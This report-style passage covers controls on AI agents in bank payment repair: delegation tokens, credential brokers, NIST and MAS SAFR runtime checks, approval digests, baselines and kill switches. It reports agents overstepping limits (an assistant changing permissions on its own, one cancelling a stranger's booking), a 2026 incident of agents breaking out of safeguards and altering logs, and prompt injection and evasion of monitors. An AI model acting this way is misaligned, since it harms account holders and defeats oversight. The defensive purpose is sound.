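The payment-repair agent might hand a second agent the task of finding the account number in scanned invoices. The second agent needs to read the cleaning company's invoices but does not need to propose amendments. Authority should shrink in this way at each handover, a reduction that *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) calls attenuation.

A token service can prevent permissions from expanding by refusing to exchange a token for one that permits more. Some tokens, such as macaroons, have this restriction built in. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add limits to it before passing it on but can't remove any. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with scopes chosen for the task.

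Narrowing permissions at each delegation doesn't stop an agent from returning false information to the agent that called it. The invoice reader can't propose an amendment, but it may return a false account number from an invoice to the payment-repair agent, which can propose one. The payment-repair agent should therefore treat the invoice reader's answer as unverified.

The receiving system also needs a record of how a request reached it. Token exchange can provide this by placing one actor field inside another, with the latest agent on the outside. In an example from Webland's *Delegation & Agent Chains*, the token for an agent that executes a task lists the agent that planned it and, nested inside that entry, the agent that coordinated the work. According to an IETF draft on these chains, however, the earlier actors "remain informational only". A system that follows the standard records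 them but doesn't use them to decide whether to allow a request.

Experts disagree about how much of this problem remains. Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, a vendor's article, argues that the choice of protocol is settled because Uber, Amazon's cloud business and an industry coalition all arrived at token exchange. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over successive exchanges. The draft, which has a co-author at JPMorgan Chase, proposes six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain they reveal and whether each step carries cryptographic proof.

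IETF's *Identity Propagation Context* (2026), a July draft, treats a single handover as largely solved, but not a longer chain that systems can verify at each step, limit in length and revoke. In the meantime, a company that controls its own token service can set its own rules. At Uber, tokens list the participants in the chain, and receiving systems can use both the person's and the agent's identity, according to InfoQ (2026). The lack of a solution for longer chains matters more when a bank's agent passes work to a vendor's agent, because the two companies' systems may record and check the chain differently.

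Withdrawing authority is harder than passing it on. If the bank cancels the payment-repair agent's token, the invoice reader still has its own. A system that checks only signature and expiry will keep accepting both tokens, because cancelling a token doesn't change its signature or expiry. The bank can limit the problem by setting short expiry times and having its token service refuse further exchanges from a withdrawn agent. In an emergency, it also needs a faster way to cut access.

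Withdrawing access needs more care when an agent serves several others. The invoice reader might also work for the bank's auditors, who still need it after the bank retires the payment-repair agent. Zhou and Zhang describe the VERA proposal, which maps who has authorised whom. When someone withdraws one authorisation, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent route still authorises it.

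Some effects of an agent's work remain after the bank cancels all its tokens. A second agent may continue work that its parent agent has abandoned, and saved data may remain available after access to the source has ended. In the supplier example, the proposed account number stays in the release queue, so somebody has to find and withdraw it.

### Using a secret the agent never sees

Some older systems and outside services accept only a fixed key. Suppose that the company behind the account-name check gives the bank one key with no expiry date. If the agent holds the key, a hidden instruction could trick it into revealing it. A broker, which is a program between the agent and the service, can keep the key instead:

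1. The agent sends the supplier's name and account number to the broker, along with its own short-lived token.
2. The broker checks the token and confirms that this agent may use the account-name service.
3. The broker takes the key from a secure store, adds it to the request and sends the request to the service.
4. The broker returns the answer to the agent without the key.

The broker protects the key from theft, but the agent can still misuse the service through the broker. Thakker describes several ways brokers go wrong. A broker that adds a key to any request becomes a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone can trick into using its authority for them. If all agents share one credential behind the broker, the target system can't tell them apart. A credential store on the same machine as the agent gives little protection if an attacker takes over that machine.

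A broker therefore needs a short list of permitted destinations and separate permissions for each agent. It also needs strong protection, because an attacker who controls it may be able to use every key it can reach. In a comment to NIST about software-development agents, Project Navi proposes running the untrusted agent, the broker and the program that performs privileged work in separate containers.

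SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, gives the broker less discretion. A user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself. If a user approved the payment-repair agent's request to check one account number, the agent could not use that approval to check another.

### The NIST project

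NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products, published its concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper contains questions, not rules, about how to identify an agent, delegate authority to it and link its actions to a person's approval. It covers OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, among other standards.

The project's scope leaves out much that matters to banks. It initially covers an organisation's own agents but not those from untrusted outsiders, such as an assistant that a customer uses to access an account. Its three suggested use cases are office work, security and software development, none of which involves moving money.

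The paper drew more than 600 responses. SpruceID, a digital identity company, asked the center to compare OAuth with systems in which credentials themselves carry an agent's permissions. In *Re*, the commenter astral100 (2026) recommended decentralised identifiers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) suggested requiring agents to have a certificate of safe behaviour before they act in sensitive settings. That would give a bank more information than a name alone, but the certificate would be hard to trust because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

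NIST separately asked for advice on securing agents. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others broadly agreed in their replies on unique credentials, limited permissions and fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). Some of these companies sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in these controls. Their agreement still shows that the main dispute is about how to build the controls, since few in the industry defend shared logins.

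The center has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. In October, NIST published ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that they call for a separate identity for each agent, minimal and temporary access, and a clear division between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

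NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with working examples. The announcement of Galluzzo's 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still called the project "planned". Banks deploying agents now can use the principles as a checklist, but they don't yet have a tested NIST design to copy.

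### Fixed roles or permissions for each task

A role is a fixed set of permissions for a job. It is easy to review, and the agent rarely has to wait for access. But a role has to cover every case the agent might handle. If the bank has 4,000 suppliers, the payment-repair role may let the agent read all their invoices and messages at any time. With permissions set for each task, the agent could read only the cleaning company's records, and only during the repair. An attacker who took over the agent with a hidden instruction would then have access to only that supplier's records.

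Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives a practical reason for narrow permissions. It describes first-hand a test of an office assistant that could file requests for data access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and, without being told to, tried to change the permissions directly.

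The article proposes giving an agent authority for one exact request. An employee sees what the agent will submit and confirms it, and the system then accepts a matching request only once. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the same request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second one. A bank could use the same method to avoid recording a repeated payment proposal twice.

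The main objection is that setting an agent's permissions requires guesswork. The concept paper also asked for advice on this problem. Zhou and Zhang explain that an agent may discover which record or tool it needs only after seeing earlier results. For example, if two invoices show different account numbers, the payment-repair agent may need to check the supplier's contract. Permissions that exclude the contract archive would stop a legitimate repair.

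Researchers have tried to reduce the guesswork. MiniScope, one of the systems in the survey, selects permissions to cover an agent's plan after the agent has made it. This works until the agent has to change the plan. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every permitted action, so they restrict the data available to an agent and reuse the organisation's existing access rules. Their benchmarks measure how much delay this adds on large synthetic models of an organisation, but they can't show how often the restrictions would block legitimate work at a bank.

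The limits on an agent's access should come from the bank's rules and the clerk's assignment, which a supplier can't write. If the agent's own plan determines its access, an attacker who changes the plan may change the access too. For example, the agent can read about a new account number in a message in the supplier mailbox, but that message shouldn't be able to give it permission to edit the supplier register.

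The agent could instead ask a person whenever it needs more access. NIST warns that people who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, as some already do with login prompts. A bank can reserve these requests for unusual access and let the agent return other difficult cases unfinished. If clerks then complete most repairs themselves, the permissions are too narrow for the agent to be useful.

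Roles and task permissions can also be combined. The role defines everything the agent may ever be allowed to do, and each task grants only some of those permissions. This suits payment repair, where most cases need the same few records. It is less suited to money laundering investigations, where a suspicious transfer may lead to accounts that nobody could have listed at the start. An agent doing these investigations may need broad permission to read records, but it can usually work without permission to change them or send data outside the bank.

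## How is an action checked before it reaches an account or payment rail?

A valid token doesn't show that a particular payment is right, as the forged email to the payment-repair agent illustrates. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the digital identity company ChainIT, gives other examples. An agent may have a valid session but propose a payment that is over budget or goes to a new destination.

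The bank therefore needs a runtime check, which tests a proposed action against identity, permissions and limits before the action takes effect.

### Where the check belongs

SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the assistant was able to move him from fourth to third by cancelling the place of the person ahead of him. It then couldn't undo the cancellation. The commentary compares this with brokerages whose servers don't enforce the order limits shown on the customer's screen. An agent that calls such a server directly can bypass those limits.

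A bank's system has to check whose money an action involves, a kind of check the gym's system failed to make for reservations. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that helps bank staff serve customers. The design limits the agent to actions that the employee may take, the customer has authorised and the task requires. An agent working for one customer therefore can't touch another customer's account, even if the employee may work on both.

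The check has to run on the institution's own systems, at a point that every request must pass through. An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than £10,000 does not meet this requirement, nor does a checking tool that the agent can choose not to call. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules or reach the payment system another way, such as by using an old key in a configuration file.

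Blackburn and colleagues use separate credentials for proposing a payment and authorizing it. The agent's session credential lets it gather evidence and propose payments, but the software that connects to the payment rail must not accept that credential as authority to pay. For each payment that passes the checks, a separate system issues a credential that works once, for that payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.

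The check must also take its facts from the payment itself. *TrustBound* (2026), another design for payments by AI agents, gives the example of a signed checkout for $200 that arrives with a price of $1 in separate data. The service rejects it because the service relies only on the details in the authenticated checkout. A bank's check should likewise read the account number from the amended payment and ignore the agent's summary.

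### Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime

The most detailed proposal for such a check in finance is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published this white paper with industry on 3 July 2026. HSBC, JPMorgan, Mastercard and Visa were among the eight industry members involved, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), an article from a company that sells software for recording traffic between programs.

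SAFR is not regulatory guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR sets no supervisory expectations and doesn't anticipate future ones. Institutions can adapt it to their own systems or choose not to use it.

According to the white paper, banks test models before deployment and audit the results afterwards, but often have nothing that checks an agent's actions as they happen. SAFR adds a check between each decision and its execution.

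The checkpoint uses a structured record that SAFR calls the governance envelope. The envelope states what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. It also contains a trace of the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. For the cleaning company's payment, the envelope would give the old and new account numbers, the reason for the return and the email announcing the new details.

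Four components then deal with the proposal, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out:

1. **Agent identity** matches the proposal to a registered agent. If there is no match, the other checks don't start.
2. **The controls repository** is the institution's rulebook. It holds the rules that apply to the action, drawn from regulation, internal policy, product terms and the user's own instructions.
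3. **The disposition engine** compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. **The audit log** records the decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

The following invented examples show how the outcomes might work for the payment-repair agent. In each, the action is the amendment, so an officer still has to release the payment.

| Outcome | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
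| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | The agent corrects two swapped digits, and the number now matches the supplier register |
| Observe | The action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring | The agent makes the same kind of correction for the third time this month for one supplier |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | The new account number appears only in an email |
| Deny | The action stops | The agent tries to change the amount |

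SAFR lists five factors for setting the boundaries between these outcomes: whether the institution can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly the action could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic points out that judging how unusual an action is requires a record of normal behaviour. A new agent has no such record, so a bank would have to escalate more of the agent's actions at first.

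The rulebook contains two kinds of control. Generic controls, such as payment limits, give a definite yes or no. AI-specific controls, such as a test of whether the evidence is good enough, often give only a probability. If a model judges the evidence, a forged email that fooled the agent may also fool that model. A bank can reduce this risk by letting AI-specific controls make an outcome stricter but never more lenient, so that a persuasive email cannot override a fixed rule.

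### Inside the agent or in front of it

According to Fintech News Singapore, the white paper allows two setups. An institution can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces an envelope before each action, or put a gateway in front of its systems to intercept the agent's calls.

A built-in checkpoint has more information to use, because the agent can state which invoice it relied on and which alternatives it rejected. But the agent then produces the evidence used to check its own action. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false trace with no internal contradictions.

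A gateway checks the request that the agent actually sent, and it works with a vendor's agent that the bank can't rebuild. But it has less information about the reasons for the request. For example, it can detect that an account number has changed, but not that the new one came from an email. It also misses any call that doesn't pass through it.

The two methods work better together. If the envelope lists an account-name check and the gateway has no record of one, the disposition engine should deny the action. Boksic recommends this kind of comparison, and his company sells a product that would supply the second record. The comparison wouldn't catch every fraud, because an agent that obeyed the forged email would truthfully report having read it, and the two records would match.

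### What the case studies measured

The white paper has case studies from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. They cover payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement. In its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), MAS credits the payment agents with improving efficiency but gives no figure. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports that the firms tested the approach but gives no results.

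None of these accounts reports how many wrong payments the checkpoint stopped, how many correct ones it held up or how much delay it added. They are evidence that large firms found the framework usable, but they don't show that it prevents losses. MAS expects its new Future of Finance Institute to support pilots, and those could produce these figures.

Outsiders also have trouble judging a checkpoint. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that runtime controls on their own enforce limits that no outside party can inspect. It proposes a separate document stating what an agent may do and how well the institution has tested those limits. For now, customers and other banks have to rely largely on assurances. For example, the software vendor Akka says in *Agentic AI for regulated finance* that, by its own assessment, its platform satisfies all four SAFR components.

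### Two payments that pass separately

Even a simple payment limit can fail if the bank checks it incorrectly. Suppose a British bank has a second agent that can pay routine invoices from approved suppliers without asking anyone, up to £10,000 at a time and £50,000 a day. By mid-afternoon it has paid £42,000. Two copies of the agent then request £6,000 each at the same moment.

| Step | Request A | Request B |
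|---|---|---|
| Compare with the £10,000 limit | £6,000: pass | £6,000: pass |
| Read the day's total | £42,000 | £42,000 |
| Add this payment | £48,000 | £48,000 |
| Compare with the £50,000 cap | Pass | Pass |
| Pay | £6,000 | £6,000 |

The bank has now paid £54,000, which is £4,000 over the cap. Both checks added correctly, but each read the total before the other payment had changed it. Programmers call this a race condition. The overshoot grows with the number of requests that arrive together, and 20 of them would take the total to £162,000.

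The remedy is to reserve capacity in one indivisible step. The ledger reads the total, tests the new payment and sets the money aside before it looks at any other request. A payment passes only if the amount already paid, the amount reserved and the new amount together stay within the cap:

1. Request A reaches the ledger first. The sum is £42,000 + £0 + £6,000 = £48,000, so the ledger reserves £6,000.
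2. Request B comes next. The sum is £42,000 + £6,000 + £6,000 = £54,000, so the ledger refuses it.
3. Payment A goes out, and its £6,000 moves from reserved to paid. The agent has £2,000 left for the day.

Request B can wait until tomorrow or go to a person. Blackburn and colleagues require the reservation to be made before any system issues authority to pay. In their own example, two requests for $4,000 arrive when $5,000 of a monthly allowance remains, and only one succeeds.

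*Provable Authority* describes a design and reports no measurements, but in *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) measured the same race in budgets for the money agents spend on calls to AI models. Several agents drawing on one budget without coordination overspent in all 30 runs, but in none of 30 runs with a properly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports by developers and users, which show that the problem recurs in real software but not how common it is.

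A reservation protects the cap only if every payment draws on the same ledger. If ten copies of the agent each have their own £50,000 allowance, the cap is effectively £500,000. The ledger also needs to reject nonsensical amounts, as the one in *TrustBound* does. Otherwise, a request to pay minus £6,000 might add £6,000 to the day's capacity.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

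If a payment fails, the ledger should release its reservation. But if the connection drops after the bank sends a payment and before it gets an answer, the payment may have failed or may be about to complete.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) shows how a seemingly reasonable refund to the budget can let spending exceed the cap. In the British bank's case, payment A would time out and the ledger would release its £6,000. Request B would then reserve that £6,000, and its payment would go through. If payment A completed after all, the total would be £54,000 again.

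Under the paper's rule, the bank keeps the reservation until it learns the payment's outcome, however long that takes. Blackburn and colleagues add that before trying again, the bank must use the payment's reference to check its status with the payment rail. Otherwise it could pay one invoice twice. Keeping reservations open means that a few unresolved payments can use up the day's capacity and hold back legitimate ones. When the bank can't recall a payment, this is usually the less harmful mistake.

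### When a person must approve

Blackburn and colleagues would let an agent make payments within fixed limits without human involvement, arguing that confirming every transaction would make the delegation pointless. A person would step in when a payment crosses a limit, for example because the payee is new, the destination account has changed, the amount is too high or the payment rail is irreversible.

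In one example, an agent may pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When it prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, the finance director and a second authorised person must both approve it. Their approval covers only that payment, so the agent's limit stays at $5,000 per payment.

Most of these triggers suit the supplier payments in this example, but the one for irreversible rails is hard to apply literally. A bank that makes most of its payments through an instant scheme would have to refer nearly all of them to a person. It would do better to combine this trigger with the others, so that a small instant payment to a known account goes ahead but one to a new account waits for a person to check it.

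The approval must also apply to the exact payment that goes out. Otherwise an agent could show the officer one account number and submit another. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the amount, recipient and account.

Blackburn and colleagues do this with a digest, a short code that a program calculates from the details of the payment. Changing any material detail produces a different code. The officer sees the readable details and approves their digest. The software at the payment rail then recalculates the digest from the instruction it is about to send, and refuses the payment if the two don't match. If somebody alters the cleaning company's account number after approval, the officer has to decide again.

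The digest can't detect a fraudster's account number if it was there from the start. Blackburn and colleagues list this among the remaining risks, noting that an authorised person can approve a payment after being deceived about the invoice or the payee.

The approval process also needs to be designed. According to SAFR, escalation today often amounts to "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. A bank should set a deadline for each request and refuse any that go unanswered. If unanswered requests were approved automatically, an attacker could get the forged invoice paid by sending it when no one was likely to review it, such as on a Friday evening.

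### When one agent checks another

A bank may want to save time by having a second agent check the first one's payments. Giving the two agents separate logins formally satisfies segregation of duties, but separating the duties in practice requires more than that.

If one employee can edit both agents' instructions, that employee controls both how the payment is prepared and how it is checked. The agents therefore need different owners, and neither owner should be able to change the other's agent. The preparing agent also shouldn't be able to send free text to the checking agent, because the text could carry the hidden instruction along with the account number. The checker should receive the payment's fields and collect its own evidence.

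If both agents run the same model, the second may add little protection because it can miss the same errors as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) draws on a result from machine learning that a second checker helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases. Suppose each agent misses one wrong account number in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they have the same blind spots, both miss it in nearly 10% of cases, so the second agent adds almost no protection despite its cost.

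There is little evidence for buying the checker from another company. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models from several companies review one another's program code. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces, half of them wrong. Seven lenient models, including four of Anthropic's Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. Three strict models, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. When shown a correct and a wrong answer to the same request, the models accepted the correct one and rejected the wrong one in only 4–19% of cases.

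*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested the effect of changing the checker for an agent built on Gemma-4-31B. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Gemma-4-31B as the checker, the rate of serious errors fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 5.9. The test therefore found no clear benefit from using a different model, though it was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

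Neither experiment involved payments. A fixed rule can check whether an account number matches the supplier register without a model, so a checking agent is left with the cases that need judgment. Those cases look more like the code reviews, which are more open-ended than matching account numbers.

A checker's sources of information may matter more than who built it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that an outside checker can repeat the first model's errors, while the first model might avoid them if it had information from an independent source. A checker that reads the same forged email as the agent that prepared the payment has little chance of finding the fraud, but one that looks up the account on file has a better chance.

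Before a bank relies on one agent to check another's payments, it can measure how often both miss the same errors. It can give both agents the same old payments, including some with account numbers it knows to be false, and calculate what share of the false numbers missed by the preparer the checker also misses. Until that share is low, the checker should be able to stop a payment but not release one. The worst it can then do is delay good payments, though that would still be a nuisance if it rejected as many as the strict models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* did.

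### Does approval become a formality?

The obvious objection to human approval is that nobody can examine so many payments properly. SAFR calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the volume and speed of agents. An agent working at BNY's reported speed for address checks would prepare at least 960 payments in an eight-hour day. If each review took two minutes, reviewing them all would take 32 hours, the full working day of four officers. If the bank assigned only one officer, that officer would have to approve the payments with very little checking.

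Greater accuracy may make this worse, because a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs that sometimes contained one wrong figure and could look up the true figures. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or nine, switching from none to nine at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. This suggests that when the checker is an AI, the work of a preparing agent with a 1% error rate could go without any real check. The paper doesn't claim that people behave the same way.

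The objection to having an officer approve every payment is right, and the best answer is to ask for far fewer approvals. If fixed rules handle known suppliers and small amounts, and 2% of the 960 payments a day go to the officer, that leaves about 19 to review. At ten minutes each, they take a little over three hours, which leaves time to telephone suppliers. But the bank then relies much more on the rules, because a fraud that satisfies them never reaches the officer, so it should add a few randomly chosen payments to the officer's queue.

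The bank can also make it harder for the officer to approve a new account number without checking it. The release screen could leave the account number field empty instead of showing the new number beside an "approve" button. The officer would call the cleaning company on the phone number in the supplier register and type in the account number the company gives, and the system would compare it with the agent's. The screen should hide the agent's note until the officer has finished, so that an officer who skips the call can't copy the number from it.

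## How can a bank watch an agent and stop it?

A runtime check tests actions one at a time, so it can miss harm that shows only across many of them. The payment-repair agent's token lets it read any payment in the system, and reading payments is part of its job. If it reads 3,000 in an afternoon, somebody may be using it to copy the bank's payment records, but each read still passes the check. So a bank also has to watch what an agent does over hours and weeks. It needs a kill switch too, which cuts off an agent's access and stops the processes it started.

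### From watching staff to watching agents

Banks already monitor people with privileged access, partly because regulators expect it. MAS's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021) call for financial institutions in Singapore to log and review the activity of privileged accounts, and to monitor service accounts for suspicious use. The *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* require certain large firms to monitor privileged access and to manage it with a dedicated system. Both concern accounts, so they plausibly cover an agent that has an account.

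One common method is session recording. When a database administrator logs in, software captures the screen, the typed commands and the system's responses, as hoop.dev's *NIST 800-53 Privileged Session Recording* explains. An agent often works without a screen, so the nearest equivalent is a log of every tool call, including what the agent sent and what it received.

A recording is of limited use if nobody looks at it until the next audit. Keeper Security's *Why banks need real time privileged session monitoring* (2026), a vendor's article, gives the example of a hijacked administrator account that starts unauthorised transfers and then tries to alter the transaction logs. Because the account is legitimate, some alerts may not fire, and the bank may learn of the fraud only at a later review. An agent could make hundreds of payments before then. Recording probably doesn't deter an agent the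 way it deters staff, so most of the benefit must come from a program that reads the log while the agent works and can interrupt it.

NIST's 2018 draft guide *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, by Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, combines monitoring and auditing with authentication to quickly detect unapproved use of privileged accounts. NIST stopped developing the draft in July 2022 without finalizing it.

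Banks also compare people with their own past behaviour. Software learns when a clerk usually works, which systems they open and how many records they read, and it flags departures from that pattern. Microsoft's identity management product, Entra, has a version for agents that flags one if it opens unfamiliar resources, signs in far more often than usual, tries to access something it has no permission for, or acts for a user whose own account looks compromised. Microsoft lists all of these detections as offline, meaning they flag an agent after the event and can't stop the action that triggered them.

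They also mostly concern sign-ins and access. An agent that writes a fraudster's account number into the usual field, at the usual pace, probably wouldn't set off any of them. A bank also needs to track business measures, such as how often the agent changes an account number or whether two unrelated suppliers suddenly have the same one.

A bank can compare an agent with other copies of it, much as a manager compares clerks in the same job. If one copy out of ten starts proposing new account numbers three times as often as the rest, it may have read a hidden instruction, or it may have received a batch of suppliers that recently changed banks. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating security alerts, compares each suspicious item with the most similar one on file and with harmless items of the same type. Under its instructions, a difference counts as an anomaly only if the behaviour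 also looks suspicious in itself. Comparing copies won't reveal a fault that all ten share, so the bank should also compare their repairs with those that clerks used to make.

Alerts on unusual access are easier to write for a narrow agent than for a person. A relationship manager may have a good reason to open almost any client's file. The payment-repair agent has five systems to read and one field to change, so any attempt to read or change anything else should trigger an alert, even if the system blocks it.

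*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, offers some support for relying on such fixed rules. It found that in cybersecurity, descriptions of known threats written by people have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags. But the experts interviewed for the study considered anomaly detection the most practical way to find threats nobody has seen before.

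### What is normal when the agent changes?

A baseline describes routine activity. For the payment-repair agent, it might record 400 repairs a week, a changed account number in 15% of them, and two invoices read per repair. MAS expects institutions to keep baselines for their systems and to review and update them regularly.

Even for human users, modelling normal behaviour takes a lot of work. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that each user's normal behaviour shifts over time, that analysts who know the organisation have to adjust the model, and that a model built on one company's users rarely transfers to another. An agent's behaviour can change completely overnight, whereas a clerk's usually shifts gradually.

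| What changes | Effect on the baseline | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The new model may read six invoices per repair instead of two, so ordinary work sets off alerts | Run both models on the same old cases and compare their behaviour |
| The instructions | An instruction to check contracts sends the agent to an archive it never used before | Record the change and allow for that access only |
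| The task | Salary payments have different payees, amounts and busy days | Discard the baseline and start again |

The bank should store each baseline of the agent's normal behavior with the versions of the model, instructions and tools that produced it. While the bank collects a new baseline, it knows little about what is normal, so it should lower the agent's payment limits and have staff check more of the agent's work. Loosening the alert thresholds to stop false alarms during this period could also suppress a real alert.

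A sudden shift in an agent's behaviour may be the first sign that a vendor has replaced the model without telling the bank. The bank should ask the vendor about the shift before accepting the new pattern as normal.

A stable baseline can also mislead. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes "baseline normalisation" as a weakness of methods that learn from past data, and notes that many automated agents run quietly and steadily, without the sharp deviations that such methods look for. The AI security analyst in Patel's account searched payroll data without approval. If it had done so from its first day, software that learned from its behaviour would have counted the searches as routine. Somebody therefore has to compare the baseline with the purpose and permissions in the agent's register entry.

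### What US banks changed after July 2026

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, led several large and mid-sized US banks to tighten controls on their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Several set up internal teams to study how the models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' systems had similar weaknesses. The sources said that no bank had so far been affected by such an incident. The report, which the Hindustan Times also carried, attributes each measure to a number of unnamed sources:

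| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what internal agents can access, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created | Four |
| Keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach | One in one passage; three say that banks tested, reinforced or extended such controls |
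| Separating agents from other technology and including them in existing identity and access programmes | Two |
| Restricting agents' credentials and activities, and isolating test systems from live ones | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Creating backup plans, and testing backup processes for functions such as loan processing | One |
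| Treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits | One |

The limits on running time and workload are the least well supported of these measures, but they are among the more useful because they don't depend on detection. An agent that must stop after two hours will stop even if nobody has noticed that it went wrong. Keeping records out of an agent's reach prevents it from altering the evidence of what it did. OpenAI's agents sometimes altered such evidence on a small scale.

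Reuters had four sources, but they may know the same few banks, none of which it names. It reports that banks are "studying" how to detect borrowed credentials and "reviewing" kill switches, which is good evidence of concern but weaker evidence of working controls. Naresh Raheja, a former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told Reuters that banks now put much more emphasis on monitoring after deployment, because agents can then behave in ways that testing didn't reveal.

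One source said that the incident made banks more reluctant to adopt the newest models. Holding off may be the most immediate control, but Anthropic's sandbox results suggest that older models may go past barriers more often.

### Catching an agent behind an employee's login

An agent that uses an employee's login defeats several controls at once. The log records the agent's actions as the employee's, the monitoring software compares them with the employee's usual activity, and segregation of duties fails if the employee can release payments.

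A bank may be able to detect an agent that works through a web browser by how it types, scrolls and moves the mouse. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with people and found that these behaviours reliably distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The technical details that a browser exposes about itself were of limited use for this.

A detector also needs a separate category for agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that detectors with only two categories, human and bot, classified 30–39% of agent sessions as human. With a third category for agents, the detector made no errors in the paper's tests, even when the agents replayed real people's cursor movements.

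That perfect score probably overstates what a bank could achieve. All 1,025 agent sessions came from Claude operating Chrome through the same automation tool. The human sessions were collected separately, from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The agent sessions were identifiable by how the tool clicked, so an agent using a different tool might not show the same sign. An agent that sends requests directly to a bank's server produces no mouse movements to analyse.

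The bank can also check employees' computers for agents that staff run without approval. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) looks for a program that both communicates with an AI model and acts on the machine, for example by running commands or controlling a browser. The paper argues that neither a connection to a model nor unusual behaviour is enough to identify an agent. An ordinary chatbot, for instance, also connects to a model.

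A bank can sometimes also detect an agent by its high volume of activity, as in TechTarget's case of the departed employee's login. But this works only when the agent is very active. An agent that used a payments officer's login to release a single payment would look much like the officer.

For that case, prevention is more dependable than detection. The bank can require the officer to touch a physical security key or use a fingerprint for each release. It can also refuse any employee login from a server that runs agents, a fixed rule that should produce few false alarms.

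### Nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would catch about nine harmful actions a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the day's alerts take about 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 analysts. Each analyst would investigate around 48 alerts a day and on many days find no real ones, which would likely lead them to close alerts without reading them.

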